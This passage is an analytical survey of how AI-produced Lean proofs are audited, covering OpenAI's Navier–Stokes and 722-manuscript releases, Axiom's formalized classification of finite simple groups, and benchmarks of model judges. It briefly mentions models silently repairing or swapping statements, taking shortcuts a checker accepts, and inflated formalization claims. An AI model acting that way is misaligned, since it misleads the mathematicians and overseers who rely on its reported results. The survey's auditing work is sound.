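One could try to avoid the problem by translating the finished Lean proof back into ordinary prose. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would still have to check the new prose against both the Lean proof and the original argument. This is true if the aim is to validate the original paper, but someone who only wants a correct, readable proof can skip the comparison with the original. They would still have to check the new prose carefully, and could consult the Lean code wherever a step was unclear.

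Human readers have started to rewrite the written proof. Lei and Ren (2026) rebuild the vortex in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, and add the pulses in a second paper. The two papers total more than 280 pages. Lei and Ren claim no original mathematics, although they introduce a new linear model to explain the inner part of the vortex. They also point out where they depart from OpenAI's text. For example, they choose the pulses to cancel all of the unwanted stress, while OpenAI's version cancels only the leading part at that step. They also reconstruct the pressure once per round of corrections, without OpenAI's intermediate reconstructions.

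This work gives mathematicians an argument that specialists have gone through and can explain, which the Lean code does not provide. Because of the changes, it does not check OpenAI's paper line by line. Constantin and colleagues also studied the construction closely, but they say they do not claim to have verified it, and they list the statements they rely on.

Work of this kind now tends to come after the announcement. Fortnow observes in Computational Complexity that Lean has become a time-stamp, a way to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had announced AI-assisted results on related equations hours before OpenAI, also released papers before finishing a readable account. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster apologized that one of the three papers "can only be described as AI slop".

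### A definition that refers to nothing

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. In their example, p is a polynomial in a variable n and several unknowns, all natural numbers. A textbook defines N as the least n for which p = 0 has no solution, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and remarks that obviously (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The identity is trivial, but the definition assumes that some n without a solution exists. Let p be x + y − n. Then x = n and y = 0 always solve p = 0, so there is no such n, and neither N nor r refers to anything. In their view, a faithful translator should refuse to translate the passage. Yet this Lean version, a shortened form of theirs, compiles:

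```
noncomputable def N : ℕ :=
  sInf {n : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n}

noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (N + 1)

theorem identity : (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

The function `sInf` returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Here the set is empty, so Lean takes N to be 0 and r to be 1, and the identity holds.

The 0 is a default value. A Lean function has to return something for every input of the right type, so Mathlib's developers choose a value where ordinary mathematics has none. Division by zero and divergent series give 0 in the faulty benchmark statements for the same reason. The convention is convenient because rules such as (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c then hold without a condition on c. It does no harm as long as the person writing the statement adds the necessary conditions, but Lean gives no warning if they are missing.

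Default values also matter for the Navier–Stokes statement. In Mathlib, a function that has no derivative at a point gets the derivative 0 there, and a function without a finite integral gets the integral 0. If a careless Lean version of the prize problem defined kinetic energy as the integral of |u|², flows with infinite energy would count as having energy 0. Version A, which says that a smooth solution with bounded energy always exists, would become easier to prove. Version C would become harder, because it would have to exclude the infinite-energy flows too. OpenAI's pressure-flux theorem avoids this problem by pairing each bound on a norm with a separate condition that the corresponding integral is finite.

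### Why the general problem is harder than halting

It is easy to see that the definition fails for x + y − n. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial with at least nine unknowns besides n, whether the definition fails, even if the algorithm can use an oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem.

The proof uses a theorem about Hilbert's tenth problem, the question of whether an algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions. For any computer program, one can write down a polynomial p such that, for each input n, the equation p = 0 has a solution exactly when the program stops on n. The textbook's number N therefore exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input.

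With an oracle for the halting problem, we can test whether a program stops on each input, one at a time. If the program runs forever on some input, we eventually find that input. But if it stops on every input, the search never ends, so it can't confirm that the program always stops. The theorem shows that no other method using the oracle can solve the problem either. Definitions with more alternations of "there is" and "for every" give harder problems, with no upper limit on the difficulty. This is the precise meaning of the claim that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem.

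The theorem rules out a translator that always gives either a faithful translation or a refusal and is never wrong, but not one that sometimes reports that it cannot decide. Similarly, models now prove many mathematical statements even though no algorithm can decide all of them. Authors who define "the least n such that" something holds usually prove that such an n exists or rely on a known existence result. Unless people can solve problems that no algorithm can, the limit also applies to human translators and is no reason to prefer them.

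Another Lean function, `Nat.find`, offers a way around the example. It returns the least number with a property but requires a proof that such a number exists. A translator who can't supply the proof can put `sorry` in its place, which leaves the gap visible without deciding whether N exists. This preserves what the textbook claims, including the unproved assumption, just as a Lean statement can faithfully express a false conjecture. Bastounis and colleagues would presumably still object that this is not a translation of a meaningless passage.

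The impossibility theorem doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches either. Lemma 8.6 and equation (10.19) are clear enough to translate, but GPT-6 Astra proved different statements.

A failed project at Meta is better evidence of the risk in practice. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced Lean translations of 26 mathematics textbooks, with about 45,000 declarations, and relied mainly on other AI systems to check their meaning. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who read the code. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the system had proved exactly the parts of an algebraic geometry book that were already in Mathlib. These errors did not require undecidable definitions, and people who knew the mathematics and could read Lean found them quickly.

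### The external force

A separate dispute concerns how the problem is stated. Charles Fefferman's official description of the prize problem offers four versions, and a proof of any one of them settles it. Versions A and B say that smooth solutions always exist without an external force, in infinite space and in the periodic case respectively. Versions C and D say that solutions can break down, and they let the solver choose a smooth force. A and C do not contradict each other, so solutions might break down only when a suitable force acts on the fluid.

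Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that most specialists had been working on the case without a force, because they wanted to know whether a fluid's own motion can make it blow up. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that "the Clay Problem is settled" but that the main problem for the equations is not. Diego Córdoba, who developed the forcing approach with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, defended it by saying that every known fluid is under some kind of external force. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled to see the problem solved, and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

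A statement audit can't resolve this disagreement, because Silvestre objects to version C itself. His objection would stand even if the Lean theorem matched version C exactly.

Córdoba's point is true, but ordinary gravity could not produce the motion in OpenAI's solution. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) proves that a fluid starting at rest stays at rest if the force is conservative (the gradient of a potential). Uniform gravity is such a force, and in a fluid of constant density the pressure balances it exactly. OpenAI's solution starts at rest, so it needs a non-conservative force to move.

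Constantin and colleagues show that the force is also essential near the blow-up. They consider flows that share two properties with OpenAI's: the part of the flow that is symmetric around the axis grows no faster than certain limits, and the whole flow is exactly symmetric in a shrinking core around the point of blow-up. They prove that such a flow cannot blow up if the force is real analytic in space (a convergent power series describes it near every point) and its first two derivatives stay bounded. A force of zero meets both conditions, so these flows cannot blow up without a force.

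Their proof uses the fact that an analytic function that is zero on a small ball is zero everywhere. If the force is analytic, the velocity is too, so a flow that is exactly symmetric in the core has to be symmetric throughout the region. A further argument shows that a symmetric flow within those growth limits stays smooth. The proof doesn't apply to OpenAI's flow because its force is smooth but not analytic. The force is zero outside a bounded region, which is impossible for a nonzero analytic function.

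This theorem excludes unforced blow-up only for flows with both properties, so it might not apply to a modified construction whose core was only approximately symmetric. Howlett makes the broader claim that it proves OpenAI's method can never work without a contrived force. It is still unknown whether an unforced flow can blow up.

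## The Lean code released with OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, four weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families, each on one problem or a few related ones. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

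In the same announcement, OpenAI offered Lean formalizations of "many of the proofs" and promised more. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on Lance Fortnow's website, quotes the warning in the repository's README that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Buzzard points out in his November post for the Xena Project that OpenAI never claimed the Lean code covered every main result.

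Buzzard reports that about 45% of the 722 papers, or roughly 325, came with some Lean code. He also counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13%) the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. Since 325 is a number of papers and 38 a number of theorems, subtracting 38 from 325 would not give the number of papers with a formalized main theorem. His impression is that OpenAI published while some formalizations were unfinished and included what it had.

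*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), by the computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, gives a third figure for the number of machine-verified papers, 162. That may be an early count, or a count of families, since 162 is 44% of 372.

OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Formalizing them might have exposed the mistake, because a false step doesn't compile. But the experiments on silent repair suggest that if a theorem was true despite the error, a model could have corrected the sign in Lean and left the paper unchanged.

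### Lech's conjecture and Corollary 5.4

Paper 194 presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960. The multiplicity of a local ring is a whole number that measures how singular a point is. For example, the curve y² = x³ has multiplicity 2 at the origin, where it has a sharp point, and 1 everywhere else. Lech conjectured that when a local ring is extended to a larger one, the larger ring's multiplicity is at least as large as the original's, provided the extension satisfies a technical condition called flatness. The paper claims to prove this with no restriction on the dimension, residue field or characteristic of the rings.

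The main theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls this "already an impressive achievement", but the corollary is not Lech's conjecture.

A reader can find this out without compiling anything:

1. Open the challenge file, the short file that states the theorem for Comparator. The one for paper 194 is `DuttaDomain.lean`, in the folder `lean/ComparatorChallenges`. Its name is a first hint, since it doesn't mention Lech.
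2. Ignore any `sorry` in that file, since a configuration file points to the module with the actual proof.
3. Compare the hypotheses and conclusion with the main theorem in the paper, looking up any definitions that don't come from Mathlib.
4. If the two differ, go through the paper's numbered results until one fits.

The last two steps require someone who knows commutative algebra and can read Lean. Comparator can't help with them, because it compares the Lean proof with the challenge file, and here both concern Corollary 5.4.

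On the day Buzzard's post appeared, theHigherGeometer (2026) wrote on the social network Mathstodon that they believed OpenAI's document on the homotopy hypothesis was a second case. The homotopy hypothesis is an idea that relates the shapes of spaces to a kind of higher-dimensional algebra. The Mathstodon post gives no details.

### Partial coverage of famous problems

Ying Xie of Kennesaw State University wrote the most detailed survey of the release so far, *What the Machine Invented* (2026). It covers 38 of the 372 families, chosen because their problems are prominent. (The match with Buzzard's 38 theorems is a coincidence.) Xie used an AI model to read each family's papers and any Lean files, mainly to find new mathematical techniques, and also recorded what the Lean code covered.

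Xie labelled 19 families as having a formalized main result, though for two of these the reading covered only part of the claim. Another five had Lean code only for companion results or supporting lemmas, and the other 14 had no Lean proof. Four of the five show how far the code can be from the title of the paper:

| Main result | What the Lean code covers |
|---|---|
| At most three mutually unbiased bases exist in dimension six | At most five exist |
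| Hilbert's sixteenth problem: the degree of a planar polynomial system limits its number of limit cycles | A companion result on one special class, the quintic Liénard equations |
| The ionization conjecture, on how many extra electrons an atom can hold | Companion results, in more than 1,000 files |
| A forced Navier–Stokes flow can carry out any computation | Supporting lemmas for four of nine manuscripts |

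The paper in the first row concerns mutually unbiased bases. Two bases are mutually unbiased if every vector of one makes the same angle with every vector of the other. The paper's main theorem is that the largest set of pairwise mutually unbiased bases in dimension six has three members, but the Lean theorem doesn't rule out sets of four or five. The paper rules them out with a floating-point computation and error margins proved by hand, and the Lean code includes neither the computation nor the proof of the margins.

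In the fifth family, on a conjecture of Erdős about sums of reciprocals, the first reading found Lean code only for a companion result. A second look at the repository found a Lean development of the main result too, so any count of coverage depends on when it was made. It may also depend on the list used, since Xie found at least three families, including one on Naimark's problem about operator algebras, that had Lean code but were missing from OpenAI's own catalogue of formalizations. Fortnow's guide puts a "Lean" badge on every family that has a formalization in the repository, whether or not the formalization covers the main theorem.

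### Who has checked the collection

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a systematic audit of the Lean statements in the release. Buzzard wrote in November that his four questions about Lean code were still unanswered for many of the papers, but he saw no reason to expect the tests to fail.

Xie's survey comes closest to an audit of the statements. It rates the Lean statement as faithful for 17 of the 19 families with a formalized main result. For the other two, it assessed the symmetric case of the Mahler conjecture and didn't inspect the statement about zeros of the zeta function. It notes that one of the 17 statements leaves out the existence of a non-sofic group, a consequence announced with the theorem. These ratings are encouraging, but they rest largely on a model's reading, and the tests of model judges show that such readings miss errors. Xie didn't compile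 any of the code and says that the survey does not certify the proofs.

The survey also found practical obstacles. The code for one family, on how much memory randomized algorithms need, uses obfuscated identifiers, so human readers lose the hints that names usually give. The Comparator configurations that Xie inspected turn off the optional second check with Nanoda. OpenAI's catalogue lists the review status as "unchecked".

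Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled a large part of OpenAI's code, building 96 of its projects against a single version of Mathlib to measure the structure of the proofs. This is useful evidence on whether the code compiles, but Aryal did not compare the Lean statements with the papers.

On November 24 OpenAI added a 111-page paper, family 379, on the matrix multiplication exponent ω, the smallest number for which two n × n matrices can be multiplied in roughly n^ω steps. The paper's result is that ω = 9/4 over every field. This result has had the most thorough outside check of any single result in the collection. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), last updated on December 5, describes a rebuild of 592 Lean modules from that project. Two separately written checkers accepted all 95,910 declarations.

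That audit also went beyond rechecking. One part of OpenAI's paper gives a lower bound on the size of any tensor network (a kind of computing circuit) that decides whether all the entries of a list are different. The Lean code did not connect this bound to ordinary Boolean circuits, so Go Check Yourself proved a translation between tensor networks and Boolean circuits in Lean. It also constructed a circuit of moderate size that does the task. This guards against a vacuous theorem, because any lower bound would hold trivially if no circuit could do the task. The audit lists human peer review as not yet done.

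| Check | Coverage | Compiled the code? | Compared statements with the papers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie | 38 families | No | Yes, mostly by an AI model |
| Aryal | 96 projects | Yes | No |
| Go Check Yourself | One later family | Yes, with two checkers | In part |

Qiu and colleagues left out several well-known repositories maintained by OpenAI and Anthropic because these had no traceable development history. They had found likely errors in other projects by following such records. An auditor can use a change titled "Fix vacuity", for example, to find where somebody once made a mistake, but code released only in finished form has no record of such changes.

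### Reading a statement in place of a proof

DeMillo and Lipton object to the release as a whole. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that a theorem becomes reliable through a social process in which people read the proof, criticize it, simplify it and use it. That process depends on human attention, which is limited. They argue that if a company can produce proofs with almost no effort while reading them still takes a lot of work, posting hundreds at once makes mathematicians work as unpaid moderators, which they call "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem".

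Formal code helps with part of this, because a reader who wants to know whether a theorem is true can inspect its formal statement and leave the proof to the kernel. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, compared file sizes in an earlier OpenAI release of ten results, published in August 2026. The Lean proofs took up 20.6 megabytes and the files with the statements 55.6 kilobytes, about 0.26% as much.

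But those short files depend on 218 definitions that OpenAI's model wrote itself instead of taking them from Mathlib. A statement about Ramsey numbers needed only 3, while one about the difficulty of finding the closest point in a lattice needed 40, including definitions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. The metadata listed the whole project as "agent-reviewed", so the only recorded reader of these definitions was another AI system.

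One of the ten results is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain infinite groups can be recovered from an algebra built from them. The Lean statement of this result is 223 lines long, with 22 local definitions. Kallel and El Louadi estimate that someone who knows the field and reads Lean fluently could read the statement in an afternoon but would need days to certify it, and that very few people have both skills.

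Connes's conjecture concerns groups with "property (T)", a condition on all the ways a group can act on Hilbert spaces. Lean sorts its types into levels called universes, and the August definition considers only Hilbert spaces in the same universe as the group. This could in principle make the condition too weak. It is harmless for the countable groups in the conjecture, because one can restrict any such action to the part of the space generated by a single vector, and a copy of that part exists in every universe. Lean's kernel would accept the definition even if it were too weak, so an auditor has to think of checking this.

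Their other example is less convincing. Within a day of the August release, a critic argued that OpenAI's groups fail a condition of the conjecture, that every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted this, and others found an apparent error in the critique, but people were still arguing four weeks later. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that an auditor cannot settle such a dispute by reading the statement, because the answer depends on whether certain lemmas apply to OpenAI's construction. But they also say that the Lean statement includes the condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, a valid Lean proof has already settled the point, because Lean rejects any use of a lemma whose hypotheses haven't been proved. The auditor can check the other definitions instead of the construction.

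DeMillo and Lipton also stress the problem of definitions, using the 18th-century example of Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, which relates the numbers of vertices, edges and faces of a polyhedron. The formula holds for a cube, but V − E + F is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a cubical hole sealed inside it. Mathematicians took about a century to work out which solids the formula covers.

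Lean would have helped Euler, since no proof of his formula would compile under a definition of "polyhedron" that included picture frames. However, a proof would compile under a definition that admitted only cubes. The objection is therefore right that someone has to examine the definitions, but formalization does reduce the problem.

Two of their other arguments don't apply to the Lean code. The first is that a mathematician has to trust the model's hidden reasoning, but the kernel checks the finished proof however the model arrived at it. The second is that OpenAI's withdrawals are a sign that the automated pipeline is fragile, but the papers withdrawn over the sign error had no Lean code, so they are evidence about the unformalized part of the release. The objection that the kernel can have bugs is stronger, and there were real examples of such bugs in 2026.

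If a specialist needed two days to audit the statement of each of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the audit would take 580 working days, or between two and three years for one person. That is far less work than refereeing hundreds of papers, some of them 170 to 200 pages long. Finding the specialists would be harder, because the release runs from number theory to mathematical physics, each field needs its own reader, and none of them is obliged to do this work for OpenAI.

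### What an audit leaves undone

This kind of audit establishes that a theorem is true, but mathematicians usually also want to know why. DeMillo and Lipton argue that a verified proof nobody can read carries a single bit of information. As a test, they invite AI companies to pick one result, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can explain the argument and answer questions from the audience.

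Something similar happened in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Kallel and El Louadi recount that five mathematicians published a shorter, human-verified version of the proof on the day of the announcement and explained which earlier ideas it used. The result became part of the mathematical literature within weeks. The October release was much larger, with 372 families rather than a single result read by five experts.

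Such proofs can still be useful. Most of OpenAI's manuscripts are papers in ordinary mathematical prose, with or without Lean code, and people can take ideas from them. In the survey, Xie extracted a lemma from a paper on depth-three circuits, which have three layers of logic gates. Xie reports using it to obtain a lower bound on the size of circuits of every fixed depth from three up. The original paper had stated only the depth-three case.

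The Lean proofs are a worse place to look for ideas. Aryal estimated how much shorter each proof could become if its author proved every repeated piece once and reused it. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible reduction, compared with 73% in Mathlib. Part of this gap comes from automated commands, since it narrows to 55% against 86% in proofs that don't use any. Aryal also found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib. Intermediate claims in human proofs often mark steps worth remembering, but many in OpenAI's proofs serve no purpose.

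*A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) describes a related problem with libraries that AI agents maintain. These libraries check proofs well but grow faster than anyone can read them, and it is unclear in what sense mathematicians know a theorem that none of them has read. The proposal predicts that readable papers, summaries and discussions will matter more here than further verification. OpenAI seems to accept some of this, since it promised in its announcement to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI, and to improve the exposition in future releases.

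Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, makes a more personal objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Friedman believes claims that Lean has verified, but regards doing so as basically an appeal to authority. On this view, a mathematician comes to know a theorem by trying to doubt it and failing. Friedman borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis, the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Anyone who tries to picture a third meeting point will soon see why there can't be one. Lean carries out the doubting mechanically, and its users get a certificate without that experience.

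This is a fair description of what a Lean certificate gives most people, but much the same is true of ordinary mathematics. Mathematicians routinely cite theorems whose proofs they have never studied, trusting the author, the referee and the journal. A Lean proof is at least easy to recheck, since anyone with a large enough computer can run a different checker on it. Judging again whether the formal statement matches the paper is harder, because each new reader has to know the subject. For most of the October release, no one has yet published such a judgement.

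## The classification of finite simple groups and its machine-written definitions

On October 26, 2026, the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is widely considered the longest in mathematics. The headline theorem takes only five lines and, unlike the code for Lech's conjecture, concerns the intended result. But it depends on definitions that AI systems wrote, and nobody has reported checking all of them.

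### What the theorem lists

A cube has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same. Doing two of them in a row gives one of the 24, and each can be undone. A collection of transformations with these properties is a group. Finite groups break down into smaller ones, somewhat as whole numbers break down into primes, and mathematicians call a group simple if it can't be broken down. The cube's rotation group breaks down into one group with three elements and three groups with two. The rotation group of the icosahedron, with 60 elements, is simple.

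The theorem says that every finite simple group is on this list:

| Kind | How many | Example or description |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic groups of prime order | One for each prime p | Rotations of a wheel by multiples of 1/p of a turn |
| Alternating groups | One for each n ≥ 5 | Half of the permutations of n objects |
| Groups of Lie type | 16 infinite families | Mostly built from matrices over finite number systems |
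| Sporadic groups | 26 | From M₁₁, with 7,920 elements, to the Monster, with about 8 × 10⁵³ |

Émile Mathieu found the first five sporadic groups in the 1860s and 1870s, and the sixth was not found until 1965. The hard part of the theorem is proving that none remain undiscovered. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), about 100 mathematicians proved this in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Scientific American reported in 2015 that some people put the total closer to 10,000 pages.

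### Errors in the published proof

In November 2024, a contributor to the *Zulip Chat Archive* thought it hopeless to get people to formalize the long proof of the classification, and suggested it as a standard challenge for AI. Less than two years later, Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean, more than three times as many as in Anthropic's Fermat proof. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues count 715 papers and books behind the original proof, which the agents followed.

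Most of the problems the work exposed in the published arguments were minor, such as typos, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses. But Axiom also reports 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record. The largest concerns the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Much of the classification works by studying an involution (an element that undoes itself when applied twice) together with everything that commutes with it. Roughly speaking, the Unbalanced Group Theorem identifies the groups in which the elements that commute with some involution include an unwanted normal subgroup of odd order. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton and colleagues used an alternative route to avoid the faulty argument.

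So the Lean proof is evidence that the classification is true, but it doesn't certify the 15,000 pages as written. The Navier–Stokes code had the same limitation, but for the classification, Axiom announced its departures from the text and promised a full list of errata, prepared in consultation with group theorists whose work the proof uses. Anyone repairing the literature will probably get more from that list than from the code.

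### Five lines that depend on 5,600

A human-written Lean statement of the classification has existed since 2019. van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, wrote it without attempting a proof. In today's syntax, and with simplified names, a statement of this kind looks like this:

```
theorem classification (G : Type) [Group G] [Finite G]
    [IsSimpleGroup G] :
    CyclicOfPrimeOrder G ∨ Alternating G ∨
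    LieType G ∨ Sporadic G
```

The symbol `∨` means "or". Mathlib has reviewed definitions of the terms before the final colon, and of cyclic and alternating groups, but it doesn't define most of the sporadic groups.

The statement that Axiom's system proved is in Tau Ceti, a library built on top of Mathlib. The file containing it imports more than 900 other Tau Ceti files, which total over 250,000 lines. In a November post for the Xena Project, Buzzard estimated that about 5,600 of those lines affect the theorem's meaning, because they contain the definitions. Kallel and El Louadi thought that an expert could read a 223-line statement in an afternoon and certify it in days. At that pace, 5,600 lines would take about 25 afternoons to read and probably months to certify.

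AI systems write and review all of the mathematics in Tau Ceti. People write the roadmaps, which lay out what the library should contain, and the review rubrics, which include checks for misformalizations and vacuous statements. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are incubating the project. Its maintainers say that "AI formalized definitions are, a priori, untrustworthy". They hope trust in the definitions will grow as people and models prove more theorems about them and connect them to the rest of mathematics.

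Careful reading may not be the best way to check a sporadic group anyway. One can define a group by a presentation, a short list of generators and the equations they satisfy. Van Doorn did this for most of the pariahs, the six sporadic groups that do not occur inside the Monster. For a small example, take the group with generators x and y and these equations:

x² = y³ = (xy)⁵ = 1

The presentation ⟨a, b | a² = b³ = (ab)⁵ = 1⟩ defines the icosahedron's rotation group, which has 60 elements. Changing the 5 to a 4 gives the cube's rotation group, with 24 elements, and changing it to a 6 gives an infinite group. All three definitions compile, and a reader who doesn't already know the right exponent can't easily tell which one is correct.

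### What the proof says about the statement

Buzzard calls Axiom's proof "by far the strongest evidence" that the statement is correct, because many mistakes in the classification's list would make the theorem false. The classification is unusual in this respect. A Lean proof doesn't usually show that a statement is correct, since Lean also accepts a proof of the theorem about primes equal to 4.

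It would be easy to leave the Tits group off the list by mistake. One of the Lie-type families starts with a group that isn't simple, and the Tits group is the simple subgroup containing half of its elements. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, notes that the Tits group needs a separate statement. If the list omitted it, the Tits group would be a counterexample to the theorem, so no proof would compile.

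A garbled definition usually makes the theorem false too. If a wrong exponent turned the definition of the sporadic group J₁ into that of some other group, the real J₁ would be missing from the list.

A counting argument can also show that all 26 sporadic definitions describe real sporadic groups, without anyone having to read them. It assumes that each definition describes one particular group and that none of the infinite families includes a sporadic group by mistake. There are 26 different sporadic groups, and the Lean theorem puts all of them on the list, so each of the 26 definitions must describe a different one. The names could still be wrong, because the list would be the same if someone swapped the definitions of Co₂ and Co₃.

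The proof is much weaker evidence that the definitions are not too broad. Permutations can be written as matrices, so every finite group can be written as a group of matrices over a finite number system. If `LieType` accepted all such groups, the theorem would have a short proof but would not classify anything.

A subtler mistake would be to define the Monster by a property instead of constructing it, for example by describing the elements that commute with one of its involutions. Every group that fits the description would then count as the Monster, so the proof could skip the difficult step of showing that only one group fits. The theorem would no longer rule out a second, undiscovered group with the same property.

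| Mistake in the list | Effect on the theorem | Would a proof expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Tits group is missing | False | Yes |
| The definition of J₁ gives a different group | False, unless J₁ is elsewhere on the list | Usually |
| Co₂ and Co₃ have each other's names | None | No |
| A family includes some groups that aren't simple | None, since the theorem is only about simple groups | No |
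| The Monster is any group with a certain property | Possibly weaker | No |
| Every finite matrix group counts as Lie type | Empty | No |

The length of Axiom's proof is some evidence against the last mistake. Agents would hardly need 43.1 million lines to prove an empty theorem, and models tend to take a shortcut if Lean accepts it. But Axiom gave the agents a blueprint of the published proof, so they may not have looked for shortcuts. The length is also little evidence against a definition that is only slightly too broad.

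Buzzard's argument therefore works well for the sporadic groups, provided that Tau Ceti defines each as one specific group, but less well for the 16 Lie-type families. An auditor with limited time should probably first confirm that the sporadic definitions have this form, then concentrate on the Lie-type families.

### Checks on individual sporadic groups

When Buzzard wrote in November, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions of the sporadic groups. As of early December, nobody appears to have published such a check, but there is new evidence about the largest of these groups.

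In *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, Guu (2026) connects Axiom's code to a separate Lean library about vertex operator algebras, algebraic structures that also appear in physics. The first part of the main theorem is that the symmetry group of one such algebra, the moonshine module, is isomorphic to `MonsterGroup`, taken from Axiom's repository. (Two groups are isomorphic if they differ only in the names of their elements.) The second part is that the sizes of the module's pieces match the coefficients of the j-invariant, a function from number theory, with its constant term 744 removed.

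The two libraries represented a central object, the 196,884-dimensional Griess algebra, in different coordinates, so Guu had to prove that the representations agree. An error in `MonsterGroup` could go undetected only if the other library had a matching error. That seems unlikely, so the theorem is good evidence that the definition is right. Guu doesn't say whether the Tau Ceti statement uses the same definition. If it doesn't, someone still has to prove that the two definitions give isomorphic groups.

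Guu's own theorem is named `moonshineConjecture`, but it omits the conjecture's claim about a family of functions, one for each kind of element in the Monster. Richard Borcherds proved the conjecture in 1992. A later version of the vertex algebra library proves a weaker form of the claim, without identifying the specific groups that John Conway and Simon Norton had predicted for the functions. Guu explains this in a footnote, which someone who sees only the theorem's name would miss.

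Höhn's work suggests a way to test the definitions of the other sporadic groups. If one accepts the classification as mathematicians know it, the number of elements determines a finite simple group, except for one pair of groups with 20,160 elements and certain pairs of Lie-type groups. None of these exceptions is sporadic, so to test a definition of M₁₁, it is enough to prove in Lean that the group is simple and has 7,920 elements.

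Höhn has such proofs for 15 sporadic groups. Höhn chose the objects and the proof structure, and OpenAI's Codex wrote the Lean code. Höhn also describes another public repository that reports proofs for 14 groups, two of which, J₁ and He, are not among the 15. Together the two projects cover 17 of the 26 sporadic groups, leaving the Monster and eight others.

These proofs are about the projects' own definitions and don't directly test Tau Ceti's. But an auditor could prove that Tau Ceti's version of a group is isomorphic to Höhn's, or repeat the count for Tau Ceti's version. Either would be stronger evidence than a person's report that they read the definition and found no mistake.

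### The Hodge conjecture has no proof to test it

Nobody can use a proof to check the statement of an open problem, such as the Hodge conjecture. A space defined by polynomial equations has certain algebraic invariants called Hodge classes, and the conjecture says that they all come from smaller spaces inside it that are also defined by polynomial equations. The Lean statement proposed for *Formal Conjectures* relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. This code has to define, among other things, the cycle class map, which assigns an invariant to each smaller space.

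AI provers would still expose some errors. If the Lean version of the cycle class map sent everything to zero, the formal statement would be false even for very simple spaces, and a prover could probably refute it. If the definition of a Hodge class allowed only zero, the statement would be trivially true, and a prover would prove it. For a problem this famous, an easy proof or disproof is a strong sign that the formal statement is wrong. But if an error left the statement about as hard as the real conjecture, provers would fail on it as they do on the correct version.

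Mathematicians have proved special cases of the conjecture, including the one where the smaller spaces have one dimension less than the whole. Deriving that case in Lean from the proposed definitions would be a useful test, but it would cover only part of the 10,000 lines, so people would still have to read the rest.

### Judging a statement in its context

Model judges could take over some of this reading, but most tests of them use isolated statements. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* tests whether models can also use the surrounding theory. Its benchmark has 460 pairs of informal and Lean statements, with the definitions and conventions each one depends on. Four experts linked the matching phrases in each pair and marked every discrepancy, which took about eight person-months, or roughly two to three hours per pair.

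In one example, a linear algebra textbook defines **F** early on as either the real or the complex numbers. The ProofNet benchmark's Lean version of a later exercise covers only the complex numbers. Nobody could find this error from the exercise alone. In a larger library, theorems that relied on the exercise would be restricted to the complex numbers too.

GPT-6 Astra was the best of eight models at finding defects, but it found every defect in only 34.3% of the faulty pairs. For pairs with at least two defects, the figure was 4.5%. It also failed to match the relevant passages for 68.6% of the defects that involved context. A developer who fixed everything Astra reported would therefore often leave some errors behind. Astra may still have rejected most of the faulty pairs, because a model can reject a bad statement without finding every defect in it.

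The benchmark also includes 85 pairs with so much context removed that no verdict is possible. Astra labeled only 24 of them undecidable. This matters for a library like Tau Ceti, where a judge given one file without the definitions it imports should ask for more information instead of guessing.

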